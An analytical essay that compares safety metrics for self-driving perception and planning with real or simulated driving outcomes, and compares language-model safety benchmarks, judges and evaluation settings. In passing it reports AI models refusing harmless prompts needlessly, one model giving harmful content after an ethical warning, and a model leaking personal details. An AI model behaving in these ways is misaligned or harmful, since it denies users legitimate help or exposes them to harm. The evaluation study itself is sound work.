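In one simulated scene, the vehicle approaches a junction and fails to detect a car coming from the left. Over 28 frames, the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. F1 counts missed objects, but one miss among many correct detections hardly affects it. Across 159 simulated accidents, the average F1 score for objects was 0.974 and the average object safety score was 0.697. These results came from statistical models of sensors, so they don't show whether EPSM would change the ranking of real detectors.

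### Disputes over the weights

These scores all depend on value judgements. Volk and colleagues set the factor for a likely death to 0 because they consider such a collision unacceptable, and got 0.75 and 0.5 by spacing the remaining levels evenly. This spacing makes a serious injury exactly twice as bad as a minor one (a loss of 0.5 against 0.25), which no injury data support. The labels for the scores are also a matter of choice. A score of 0.5 was "good" in the earlier metric and is "bad" in EPSM, although in both it means a low probability of minor injuries.

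Accident statistics make EPSM's weights less arbitrary, but the weights still depend on judgement. Its formulas for pedestrians include age. At an impact speed of 50 km/h (assuming the formulas use km/h), an 80-year-old has about a 29% chance of dying and a 30-year-old about 3%. Their severity scores are 0.74 and 0.60, so a tenfold difference in the risk of death raises the weight by less than a quarter. Someone who counted years of life lost might give the younger person more weight.

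Small rules in a metric can also reward the wrong behaviour. If the vehicle has detected its lane well, EPSM gives a bonus when the detector misses an object in the next lane, because the vehicle is expected to stay out of its way. There is no bonus if no such object is present. The bonus raises an intermediate score of 0.80 to 0.82, so a detector that misses a harmless car could outrank one that finds everything. In Ceccarelli and Montecchi's measures, a detector can make up for a missed object by exaggerating the danger of the objects it finds, because the numerator of R_S uses the detector's own estimates. The exaggeration lowers P_R, so the problem is visible only if the tester reports both measures.

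A single score also doesn't show why a result is low. In EPSM, an object score of 0.04 with perfect lane detection gives 0.16 before the final adjustment, and so does a lane score of 0.04 with perfect object detection, but an engineer would need to fix a different part of the system in each case. Volk et al. and Gamerdinger et al. defend the single number because it makes comparison easy, though both say it cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. The carmaker can still use the number to sort the candidates and publish its components beside it. This is useful because, as Ceccarelli and Montecchi argue, a detector with few false alarms but weak safety-weighted recall might be acceptable on a quiet motorway but not in a city.

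The metrics differ most in how far anyone has compared them with driving outcomes.

| Metric | Compared with |
|---|---|
| AP_crit and its components | Changes in a planner's path, but no collisions |
| USC-NDS | Collisions in one simulated parking task |
| EC-IoU | Planned paths that hit recorded road users, for three versions of one network |
| Comprehensive safety metric | Other detection scores only |
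| EPSM | Other scores, in simulated accidents with artificial sensors |

Better checks take a lot of computation because collisions are rare even in simulation. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares several perception systems in 465 simulated drives each and counts only collisions that braking could have prevented. The best system had two and the worst had eight. If the two systems never failed on the same drive, this difference has a p-value of 0.11, so 465 drives would be too few to confirm a fourfold difference. A carmaker that wants to know which safety metric predicts collisions would need many more drives, or scenes chosen to be dangerous, for every detector in the comparison.

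## Whether a model's ranking predicts the safety of the whole system

A detector's error can cause a collision only through the rest of the car, which includes a planner that chooses a path, a controller that steers and brakes, other sensors, and often a driver. *Model-level testing* runs a network by itself on stored inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. *System-level testing* runs the whole car, real or simulated, and records how it drives. Driving researchers usually call model-level testing offline or open-loop, and system-level testing online or closed-loop. The carmaker has ranked A, B and C at the model level but wants to know which one would make the safest car.

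### How errors grow or disappear

Each steering angle affects the next camera image the network receives, so the next angle can correct an error or make it worse. If the network steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from further left. The network may then make a bigger mistake, because its training data contained few such views.

Average error can therefore be misleading. Suppose steering network P always turns the front wheels 0.2° too far left, while Q alternates between 1° too far left and 1° too far right, switching every tenth of a second. Q's average error is five times as large, but Q drifts less because its errors mostly cancel, while P's add up. On a straight road at 10 metres per second, in a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, P would be about 1.6 metres off course after five seconds and Q only 16 centimetres, if neither corrected its drift.

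Other sensors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose detector A misses 2% of pedestrians and detector B misses 3%. Radar detects 90% of the pedestrians A misses but 99% of those B misses, perhaps because the ones A misses are often beside parked cars, where radar also works poorly. The car then fails to detect 0.2% of pedestrians with A and 0.03% with B.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, measured how much a single layer of rules can hide a driving model's failures. They adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and tested it in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes. The car failed in about 35 of 433 scenes, by causing a collision, leaving the road or straying from its route. Without a rule that limits the car's speed behind other vehicles, it failed in 103, and front collisions rose from about 15 to 76.

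The rest of the system can also cause failures. When Gao and colleagues sent the network's planned path straight to the simulator's controller, the car spun in 32 scenes. The controller had no penalty on steering, so it steered hard whenever the brakes couldn't slow the car as much as the plan required.

### Offline error and simulated driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) made the first large comparison of offline measures with driving performance in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested each at several stages of training on 25 trips, with an expert program controlling the speed. The table shows how strongly each offline measure correlated with the share of trips completed in an unfamiliar town, using only the half of the models that did best on that measure.

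| Offline measure | Strength of correlation |
|---|---|
| Mean squared steering error | 0.39 |
| Mean absolute steering error | 0.61 |
| Thresholded relative error | 0.64 |
| Errors in choosing left, straight or right | 0.65 |
| Mean squared error, on recordings with steering disturbances | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error, on recordings from three cameras | 0.77 |

The thresholded relative error is the share of images on which the steering error exceeds a set fraction α of the correct angle:

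$$\text{TRE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{|\hat a_i - a_i| > \alpha |a_i|\}$$

Here a_i is the expert's steering angle and â_i is the network's. The measure is strict on straight roads and more tolerant in bends. The three-camera result suggests a simpler improvement. Two of the cameras point 30 degrees to the side, so their images resemble the view from a car that has gone off course, and a good driver has to recover from such positions.

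Codevilla and colleagues also checked whether the model with the lowest offline error was the best driver. They varied six training choices one at a time and tested the models in two towns, giving 12 cases. The best-driving model had the lowest thresholded error (with α = 0.1) in 10 cases and the lowest mean squared error in 6. Each case had only two to four candidates, so random picks would have been right in between four and five cases on average, and mean squared error did hardly better. The 12 cases share some models, and the outcome of one trip changes a success rate by four percentage points, so the advantage of the thresholded error is less certain than it appears.

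In one comparison, two models had similar prediction errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed sometimes made a large, brief mistake in a turn, which hardly affects the average error over thousands of images.

### Where offline tests are too optimistic

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared offline and closed-loop tests scenario by scenario. They ran three public steering networks through 90 simulated scenarios, which covered every pair of values for 32 features of the road, weather, vehicles and surroundings. A network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5°, and passed in closed loop if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

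| Network | Average error on real footage | Passed offline | Passed in closed loop | Results that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.9° | 53 of 90 | 14 of 90 | 41 (46%) |
| Chauffeur | 1.4° | 75 of 90 | 18 of 90 | 57 (63%) |
| Komanda | 1.0° | 66 of 90 | 14 of 90 | 54 (60%) |

In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed offline and failed in closed loop. The two exceptions were on roads too short for the car to drift far. In one of the 150, every steering error was below 1°, but the errors built up until the car was more than 1.5 metres from the centre. An earlier version, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), found disagreement in 44% of 50 scenarios for one network and 34% for another, and in every case the network passed offline and failed in closed loop.

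The offline limit may exaggerate the disagreement. Ul Haq and colleagues chose a limit of 2.5° because they calculated that an error of that size would put a car a metre off course in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct for a car moving in a straight line 2.5° off its heading, but if the front wheels are 2.5° off, the car follows a curve and ends up about four metres off course. A stricter limit would make offline testing look less optimistic, although they report that halving it didn't change their conclusion.

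The results are less discouraging for ranking. Chauffeur passed the most scenarios both offline and in closed loop, although a lead of 18 to 14 could easily be chance. Ranking the three networks by average error on real footage would have put Chauffeur last. Within each network, the rank correlation between offline error and distance from the lane centre was below 0.5.

The researchers also looked for conditions, such as straight roads, in which offline results could replace simulation. The best rule predicted agreement between the two correctly only 71% of the time, which is too unreliable for a tester to skip the simulation.

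### Newer offline measures

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, October 2025) repeated Codevilla and colleagues' comparison in CARLA on longer, busier routes, using 82 variants of a driving network called TransFuser. The outcome was the Driving Score, the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. The correlation with this score was 0.56 for thresholded relative error and 0.22 for errors in choosing left, straight or right. The earlier study found correlations of 0.64 and 0.65, but it used the share of trips completed as its outcome and tested steering alone.

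Their own measure gives more weight to images on which the network is uncertain. They run the network several times on image i with some of its neurons randomly switched off, and let u_i be the variance of the outputs. The uncertainty-weighted error is

$$\text{UWE} = \sum_{t} \beta_t\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\gamma}\, L_t(a_i, \hat a_i)$$

where each L_t is an ordinary error measure, β_t is its weight, and γ controls how much uncertainty counts. The correlation with the Driving Score was 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure, an improvement of just over 13%. Measuring uncertainty with several separate networks raised it to 0.80.

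The correlation would probably be lower than 0.69 for new models, because Aich and colleagues optimized the weights β and report no test on models that weren't used in the optimization. All 82 models are also variants of one network. Some had 10–30% of their neurons switched off to widen the range of driving quality, and a wider range makes a high correlation easier to get.

The measure could also favour a network that is confident when it is wrong, since its worst errors would get little weight. A fairer method is to take the uncertainty weights from one network and use them for every candidate. This gave correlations of 0.67 and 0.73, depending on which network supplied the weights, so the fairer method weakens the correlation little or not at all.

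Aich and colleagues also tested small physical vehicles. In short staged scenes, the uncertainty-weighted error correlated most strongly with driving quality. On longer outdoor routes, the plain error in steering and throttle had a higher correlation with the Driving Score.

Another approach is to check whether a planned path is safe, regardless of how closely it matches a human driver's. NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, scores a four-second plan as

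$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

NC measures whether the car avoids causing a collision, and DAC measures whether it stays on the road. TTC, C and EP are scores for time to collision, comfort and progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for eight planners and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the combined score and driving quality in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. Across seven planners, the average distance from the human path had a correlation of only −0.36 with driving quality, where −1 would be ideal.

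The agreement mostly reflected progress along the route. The progress score (EP) alone had a correlation of 0.83 with driving quality, while the collision score's correlation was only 0.45. SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision score, ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for slow driving, but they also say that their protocol leaves those penalties out of the main score. The main score rewards finishing the route as well as avoiding accidents, so a metric can correlate highly with it without predicting safety.

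Gao and colleagues' results show a much weaker link. The table gives scores for six systems on NAVSIM and on three closed-loop simulators.

| System | NAVSIM | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
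| openpilot (unmodified) | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |

The rank correlation between the NAVSIM and AlpaSim columns is −0.6. This comparison favours Lao Siji and py123d_garage, because their developers trained them in AlpaSim. But the three simulators also produce different rankings, each with a different leader, though the lead on HUGSIM is only 0.001. A carmaker that validates its ranking in one simulator may therefore get a different result in another.

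Whether a ranking predicts safety also depends on which outcome is measured, because a car can score well on avoiding collisions by not moving. On HUGSIM, the unmodified openpilot had the best score for avoiding collisions, but it often stalled and completed only 22% of the route on average.

### From the simulator to a physical car

*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that safety concerns confine closed-loop testing to simulation. A small car on an indoor track can make physical testing safe. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16-scale car with a digital copy of the car and its track. The study trained three network designs separately for each setting, so it shows whether simulation ranks the designs correctly, but not whether it does so for the same trained networks.

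In normal conditions, the steering angles had similar distributions in both settings, but the cars' positions on the track did not. The physical car drove less smoothly, perhaps because of camera noise and the delay before its wheels responded. Comparing only the steering angles would not have shown this difference.

The researchers then altered the camera images during 642 one-lap drives. They scored the severity of failure in each lap from 0 (no failure) to 15 (leaving the track permanently in the first sector). Each table cell gives the average severity in simulation, then on the physical track.

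| Alteration | DAVE-2 | Chauffeur | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary corruptions | 6.0, 8.2 | 6.9, 8.9 | 9.2, 9.4 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 5.4, 11.2 | 7.0, 12.6 | 7.9, 8.5 |
| Adversarial patterns | 15.0, 15.0 | 5.1, 0.0 | 13.8, 8.1 |

Simulation ranked the designs in the same order as the physical track for all ordinary corruptions together and for adversarial patterns, even though only 58% of the individual corruption tests had the same severity in both settings. But on changes of brightness, contrast and saturation, Epoch was last in simulation and first on the track. That result comes from only 15 laps per design and setting, but a carmaker worried about dim roads should check the ranking with physical tests. The type of alteration mattered even more, since DAVE-2 was the best design on ordinary corruptions and the worst on adversarial patterns.

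Of 86 altered laps that succeeded in simulation, 25 failed on the track. Repeating only the half with the highest model uncertainty would have found 21 of those 25 failures and missed four, all severe. Stocco and colleagues report "just 5%" missed severe failures because they divide those four by all 86 laps, but four is 19% of the 21 severe failures.

Little of the evidence from full-size cars is about ranking. *RealEngine* (2025) reports that, in an open-loop test, two driving models given simulated sensor data scored within about 1% of their results on real data. That is encouraging, but a difference of that size could change the order of the second and third planners in Wang and colleagues' NAVSIM ranking, which are less than half a per cent apart.

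*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replayed recorded road events in a simulator, including 138 at intersections. Road and simulator measurements had correlations above 0.9 for both the nearest distance to another vehicle and the distance from the lane centre. All the drives used the same driving policy, so this doesn't show that the simulator would rank two policies correctly. It might be accurate for one and overestimate the safety of the other.

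Their method can correct such a bias if a tester has paired data for each candidate. Let F_i be the road result for event i, G_i the simulated result for the same event, and G′_j the result for one of k further simulated events. The estimated average on the road is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - \beta G_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

The first term corrects the simulator using real drives, and the second adds many inexpensive simulated ones. For the nearest distance at intersections, 138 road events combined with simulation gave the same precision as about 807 road events without it. The gain depends on the correlation, which was only 0.07 for a walking robot, so the simulator was almost no help there.

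*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these studies that compares driving policies on public roads. It tests three steering policies trained at comma.ai, the company behind openpilot. One learned from recorded human driving, and the other two learned in different kinds of simulator.

| Training | Offline path error | Lane-keeping tests passed | Lane changes passed | Share of distance driven with the system on |
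|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | – |
| Simulator with shifted camera views | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 48.1% |
| Simulator with generated video | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 52.5% |

The policy with the smallest offline error was by far the worst in simulated driving. The other two went to 500 drivers for about two months, and the drivers used the one with the larger offline error slightly more. But usage doesn't measure safety. Even an accident count would partly reflect how well other safeguards corrected for the policies' errors, because a separate program used radar to control the speed and the drivers could take over at any time.

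Robot arms are easier to test because people can repeat the same task safely. *DREAM* (2026) compares three control policies on two tasks, in reality and in a simulated reconstruction. The simulator mostly underestimated success by 7 to 14 percentage points, but it ranked the policies correctly on both tasks. A random order of three policies would be right one time in six on each task. The study measures ranking errors with the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, the tester finds the largest real gap between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps. A score of zero means no pairs are misordered. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends this metric alongside Spearman's rho because it gives a wrong order more weight when the real gap is large.

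### What would validate a ranking

A convincing validation compares several models, measures outcomes independently of the tests used to rank them, and records the predicted order before anyone sees the outcomes, so that nobody can pick a metric to fit them.

None of the driving studies described here meets all three conditions, although other studies that do may exist. The studies by Codevilla, Ul Haq, Wang and their colleagues used simulated outcomes, as did the check of the USC metric against parking collisions. Stocco and colleagues used a physical car but trained separate networks for it. Luo and colleagues had road data for one policy, and Goff and colleagues had it for two. None of these studies reports a ranking fixed in advance.

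*DriveE2E* (2025) explains why its researchers have not run a controlled comparison on real roads. Traffic never repeats exactly, and controlling it artificially could endanger other road users. The researchers would also have to make each network run reliably on a car's computer, with sensors that differ from the simulated ones.

A closed track avoids some of these problems. The carmaker could publish its predicted ranking, then install A, B and C in turn in the same car and run each through the same staged scenes with dummy pedestrians, in random order. Using a safety driver who doesn't know which model is running would reduce bias in the interventions. If A failed in 10% of scenes and B in 20%, and their failures were independent, about 200 scenes per model would give an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

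Three models are too few to validate a ranking method, since a random order would match the result one time in six. With five models, a random order would match the result exactly, or differ only by one swapped pair of neighbours, just 4% of the time. The carmaker could reach five by adding older versions of its detectors, as long as they aren't so poor that any test would rank them last. It would also need to repeat the trial after replacing the radar or planner, because the new part may compensate for different detector errors.

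## Ranking language models by generated prompts

The carmaker also needs a language model for its cars' voice assistant and has three candidates, X, Y and Z. A program can write many test prompts, much as it can alter pictures of road signs. Marking the answers is harder, because a question to an assistant can have many acceptable answers, whereas a road sign has one correct label.

### Answers without a correct label

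A tester can't check free text against an answer key, so the oracle is usually a *judge model*, a second language model that classifies each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. In a typical safety test, the prompt is a request for help with something harmful, such as fraud, and the judge labels the answer safe or unsafe. A refusal counts as safe.

Under that rule alone, a model that refuses everything would rank first. Testers therefore also need harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a driver's question about how to kill the engine. Refusing one of these prompts counts as a failure. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) measured both kinds of failure in 24 models, five of which are shown in the table.

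| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.4% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.5% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.7% | 98.7% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku does almost as well as the leader on harmful prompts but refuses nearly a third of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts are deliberately close to the boundary with harmful ones, so needless refusals should be much rarer in ordinary use. To combine the two columns into one ranking, the carmaker would have to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one dangerous answer.

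### How SSP-Bench makes its prompts

SSP-Bench covers safety, needless refusal, factual errors and privacy. For the first three, it generates prompts in rounds:

1. A program picks a topic and fetches material from an outside source. For safety this is a public database of documented AI incidents, and for the other two it is Wikipedia.
2. A language model writes prompts based on that material. For safety, it also rewords prompts in ways that keep the harmful aim.
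3. Each prompt has to pass three gates. The first checks that it belongs to the topic under test, the second that the source supports its label, and the third, a judge model, that it is good enough to use.
4. Three small language models, the *steering panel*, answer the prompts that pass. Their results guide the next round away from prompts that all of them handle well or all of them fail.
5. After the last round, a second panel of models answers every prompt collected so far, and a program selects the final suite from the results.

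Neither panel includes the models being ranked, because the suite might then be built around their weaknesses. That would cause the same problem as testing A, B and C only on signs that A misreads.

The outside sources are meant to keep the labels independent of the models. This works well for factual questions, since the answer is in the Wikipedia passage. It works even better for privacy, where the program inserts invented personal details into legal and medical documents and searches each answer for those exact details. Harmful intent is harder to verify. Two people labelled 200 of the safety prompts as safe, unsafe or borderline, and agreed on 93.5%. On the simpler question of whether a model should refuse, they agreed on 97.5%. Most disagreements were about dual-use requests, such as a request for a phishing email supposedly meant for security training.

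### Choosing prompts that separate the models

Let p be the share of panel models that handle a prompt acceptably. SSP-Bench gives the prompt a score for difficulty and a score for separability:

$$f_{\text{diff}} = 1 - p \qquad\qquad f_{\text{sep}} = p(1-p)$$

A prompt's separability is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of models that handle it. With ten models, separability is highest, at 0.25, when five handle the prompt. It falls to 0.09 when nine do and to zero when all ten do. The program gives separability the largest weight, but it also rewards prompts that differ from one another and from those in older tests. It measures that difference from numerical representations of the text, so unlike coverage in transformers, it doesn't require access to the models' neurons. SDS selects discriminating inputs for a similar reason, but it compares strong models with weak ones, whereas separability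 is the same whether only the strong models succeed or only the weak ones do.

This selection makes small differences easier to detect, but it also makes them look bigger. Suppose X gives an unsafe answer to 10 of 1,000 collected prompts and Y to 40, a gap of three percentage points. The program then keeps the 100 prompts that best separate the panel. If these include 5 of X's failures and all 40 of Y's, the unsafe rates become 5% and 40%, a gap of 35 points. Even the three-point gap may not match the gap in actual use, because the 1,000 prompts weren't a random sample of what drivers ask.

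In SSP-Bench, the best and worst models differ by 47.7 points on safety, compared with 14.1 points in an older ranking from fixed tests. Prompt selection accounts for only part of that spread. When Deniz and colleagues drew prompts at random from the same pool, 85% of model pairs still differed by more than one point, compared with 94% for the selected prompts. But the steering panel had already shaped the pool, so the random sample was not neutral.

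A prompt that every panel model handles has zero separability, so the program is unlikely to select it. If a newer model has a fault that no panel model has, the suite may contain few prompts that reveal it. The panel that scores the prompts consists of models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 generations, so this is a real concern for a buyer of current models.

### Stability and discrimination

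Deniz and colleagues ran the whole process three times and compared the resulting rankings. They define the stability of two runs and the discrimination of a suite as

$$\text{Stab} = \frac{1+\tau}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{Disc} = \frac{\text{pairs of models whose scores differ by more than } \epsilon}{\text{all pairs}}$$

where τ is Kendall's tau between the two rankings and ε is normally one percentage point. If there are no ties, stability is simply the share of pairs that both runs put in the same order, so two random rankings would score about 0.5. The overall quality score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low.

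| Property | Stability | Discrimination | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.966 | 0.942 | 0.954 |
| Factual errors | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.863 |
| Needless refusal | 0.927 | 0.874 | 0.900 |
| Privacy | 0.978 | 0.963 | 0.971 |

The safety ranking is very stable, and it also barely changed when the researchers replaced the steering panel with three stronger models (tau of 0.928 between the old and new rankings). The discrimination figures can overstate how well the tests separate models, because they count small gaps. The safety suite has 1,768 prompts, so for two models that are each about 90% safe, the standard error of the gap is about one percentage point, and a one-point lead means little. With a threshold of three points, discrimination is 0.826 on safety and 0.623 on factual errors.

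All three runs used the same judge and the same kind of source material, so the stability figures can't show whether either introduced a bias.

### Two properties in one score

The older safety ranking averages scores on nine fixed tests from a collection called aiXamine. It had almost no correlation with the SSP-Bench ranking (Kendall's tau −0.016, 95% interval −0.39 to 0.36). When Deniz and colleagues averaged only the seven tests that check whether a model refuses harmful requests, tau rose to 0.670 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.84).

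The other two tests run each answer through a content filter that looks for harmful language. An average of nine tests might seem safe from two odd ones, but a test's influence depends on how widely its scores vary. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Average of seven refusal tests | Average of two filter tests | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 99 | 60 | 90.3 |
| Y | 97 | 75 | 92.1 |
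| Z | 93 | 95 | 93.4 |

The refusal tests rank the models in the order X, Y, Z, and the overall average reverses that order. The refusal scores span only 6 points, or 4.7 after weighting by 7/9, while the filter scores span 35 points, or 7.8 after weighting by 2/9. The two filter tests therefore determine the overall ranking.

Similarly, the five Qwen 3.5 models handled 98–99% of the new harmful prompts safely but scored only about 42% on one of the filter tests. That one score lowers a nine-test average by more than six points, in a ranking where first and last place are 14.1 points apart. All five placed at the bottom of the older ranking.

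Deniz and colleagues attribute the low filter scores to refusals, which give the filters little text to assess. This is puzzling, since a short refusal contains nothing harmful and should pass. They also describe the filter tests as negatively correlated with the new ranking, but the correlation for their average is only −0.12, which could easily be chance (p = 0.46). The filter tests may measure something unrelated to refusal.

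The near-zero correlation depends heavily on which models are compared. Tau between the two safety rankings is about −0.10 across the 24 models in the paper's full results, but 0.26 without the Qwen 3.5 models. Tau between the aiXamine average and SSP-Bench is 0.467 on ten models that also appear in HELM Safety, another set of fixed tests.

HELM Safety supports the argument less strongly than the paper suggests. Its overall average agreed with SSP-Bench slightly better (0.600) than its refusal tests alone did (0.511). But those refusal tests include XSTest, which penalizes needless refusals. XSTest correlated negatively with the new safety ranking (−0.511), as one would expect from a test on which caution can lower the score. A buyer should therefore ask for the separate results behind any "safety score".

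Even within a single property, a model's results can vary widely with the type of prompt. In the privacy tests, GPT-5 mini leaked personal details in 0.0% of cases when the prompt looked like a database query and in 93.4% when it was a request to paraphrase a record. An assistant that summarizes a driver's messages will often get requests like the second.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes, like invalid or mislabelled pictures, can reverse a ranking if they affect the models unequally. Suppose model X gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts and model Y to 15%, and the judge catches 90% of X's unsafe answers but only 50% of Y's. The measured rates are then 9% for X and 7.5% for Y, so Y looks safer.

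This could easily happen if one model's failures are harder to detect. Deniz and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B sometimes began with an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content in full. A judge that gives too much weight to the opening would mark such answers as safe.

As a check on the first judge, a second one, LlamaGuard 4, marked the same answers to the safety prompts. The two judges ranked 20 models in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.865. But the first judge rated an average of 75% of answers safe, while LlamaGuard 4 rated 96% safe. If a carmaker required at least 90% safe answers, nine models would pass with the first judge and 18 with the second. One reason for the gap is that LlamaGuard 4 has no category for some of the harms in the test suite, including manipulation and harassment.

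The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Gemma 3 27B is 85.5% safe in the main ranking but 13.5% safe in the comparison of judges, although both figures are supposed to come from the same judge. Among the 13 models that appear in both tables, the top five are the same, but Gemma 3 27B drops from seventh place to last. This makes it hard to rely on the paper's claim that safety falls from 93.8% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 85.5% in the largest.

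Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested judges on a larger scale. They had 21 language models choose the better of two answers, and collected about 541,000 judgments on three sets of comparisons with known labels. On one of these, MT-Bench, the judges agreed with human experts 79–85% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects such figures for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

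Here p_o is how often the judge's verdict matches the human one, and p_e is how often it would match by chance. The kappa values on MT-Bench were only 0.38–0.51, which Norman and colleagues take as evidence that raw agreement greatly overstates how good judges are. Chance can't explain the whole gap, because with three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie) and a chance level of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Norman and colleagues left out human ties when they calculated raw agreement, but kappa apparently includes them, so ties probably lowered the judges' kappa considerably.

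A language model that judges well on one task may judge poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, where the labels reflect people's preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where they reflect whether an answer is correct. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in the top three on all three sets.

Repeating the verdicts doesn't reveal every problem. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when run again, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but its verdicts depended on the order of the answers. When the researchers showed it every pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would do so 50% of the time. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend swapping the order of the answers as well as repeating the test at least three times.

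Position bias can't affect a judge that is given one answer at a time, as in SSP-Bench. The carmaker can check that kind of judge with the same blind human review as for the road-sign tests, using a sample of both safe and unsafe verdicts for each model.

### Different settings, different rankings

Whoever tests a language model must choose how to word the instructions, how many worked examples to include and how to extract an answer from the model's text. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) measured how often these choices change which of two models ranks higher. It tested three small open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B) on five fixed benchmarks.

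They varied four settings. They used four prompt templates and included zero, three or five worked examples. They generated text at three levels of randomness, from always choosing the most likely next word to sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which sometimes chooses less likely words. For scoring, they either extracted an answer from the text or compared the probabilities that the model gave to a fixed list of answers. Four benchmarks had 48 valid combinations of settings each and the fifth had 12, which makes 612 evaluation cells across the three models.

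For two models on one benchmark, let N₊ be the number of combinations in which the first scores higher, N₋ the number in which the second does, and |C| the total number of combinations. The *flip rate* is

$$\rho_{\text{flip}} = \frac{\min(N_+, N_-)}{|C|}$$

Suppose X beats Y in 30 of 48 combinations, loses in 14 and ties in 4. The flip rate is 14/48, or 0.29. A tester who wanted Y to win could choose any of those 14 combinations. Two testers who each picked a combination at random would reach opposite conclusions about 37% of the time. The flip rate is 0 if one model never beats the other, and at most 0.5.

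The table shows the highest flip rate for any pair of models and how many of the six possible orders of the three models occurred. The last column excludes the two least standard settings, the template for step-by-step reasoning and the temperature of 0.7.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Highest flip rate | Orders seen | Orders with standard settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.479 | 5 | 4 |
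| BBQ | Social bias | 0.438 | 4 | 3 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate | 0.354 | 5 | 4 |
| XSTest | Needless refusal | 0.292 | 6 | 5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 0.250 | 3 | 2 |

On XSTest, a tester could get any of the six possible orders of the three models by choosing the settings. One of those orders appeared only at a temperature of 0.7.

Some of the reversals come from measuring different things. On TruthfulQA, the order never changed among the 12 combinations that used answer probabilities, and the highest flip rate among the combinations that used generated text was 0.361. The highest rate reached 0.479 only when both kinds of scoring were included. On XSTest, scoring generated text alone produced all six orders.

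The flip rate also ignores the size of a lead. Each benchmark had about 295 questions, so a model can win by one correct answer, or a third of a percentage point. Two nearly equal models would have a high flip rate by chance alone. A high flip rate is therefore a good reason not to trust a narrow lead, but it doesn't show that settings can reverse a wide one.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that three models with 7–9 billion parameters can't represent language models in general. They also stored the models' weights at reduced precision to fit them on a consumer graphics card, and did not test long conversations or attacks on safeguards. Larger models that differ more in safety may well keep their order. The carmaker can avoid much of the problem by testing X, Y and Z with the instructions and temperature that the voice assistant will use, and fixing those settings before seeing results.

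### When a language model writes the test

A model might write test questions that favour itself or related models. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had language models write 16,669 questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and understanding other people's thoughts. Six models wrote questions for every subject, and two more wrote computer science questions in English. A panel of 10 to 12 models answered them. The questions weren't about safety, but the same bias could occur in safety tests.

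Suites by different writers ranked the answering models similarly for some subjects and languages but not for others. The carmaker can check whether its ranking depends on the writer by having two unrelated models write prompts from the same source material and comparing the rankings.

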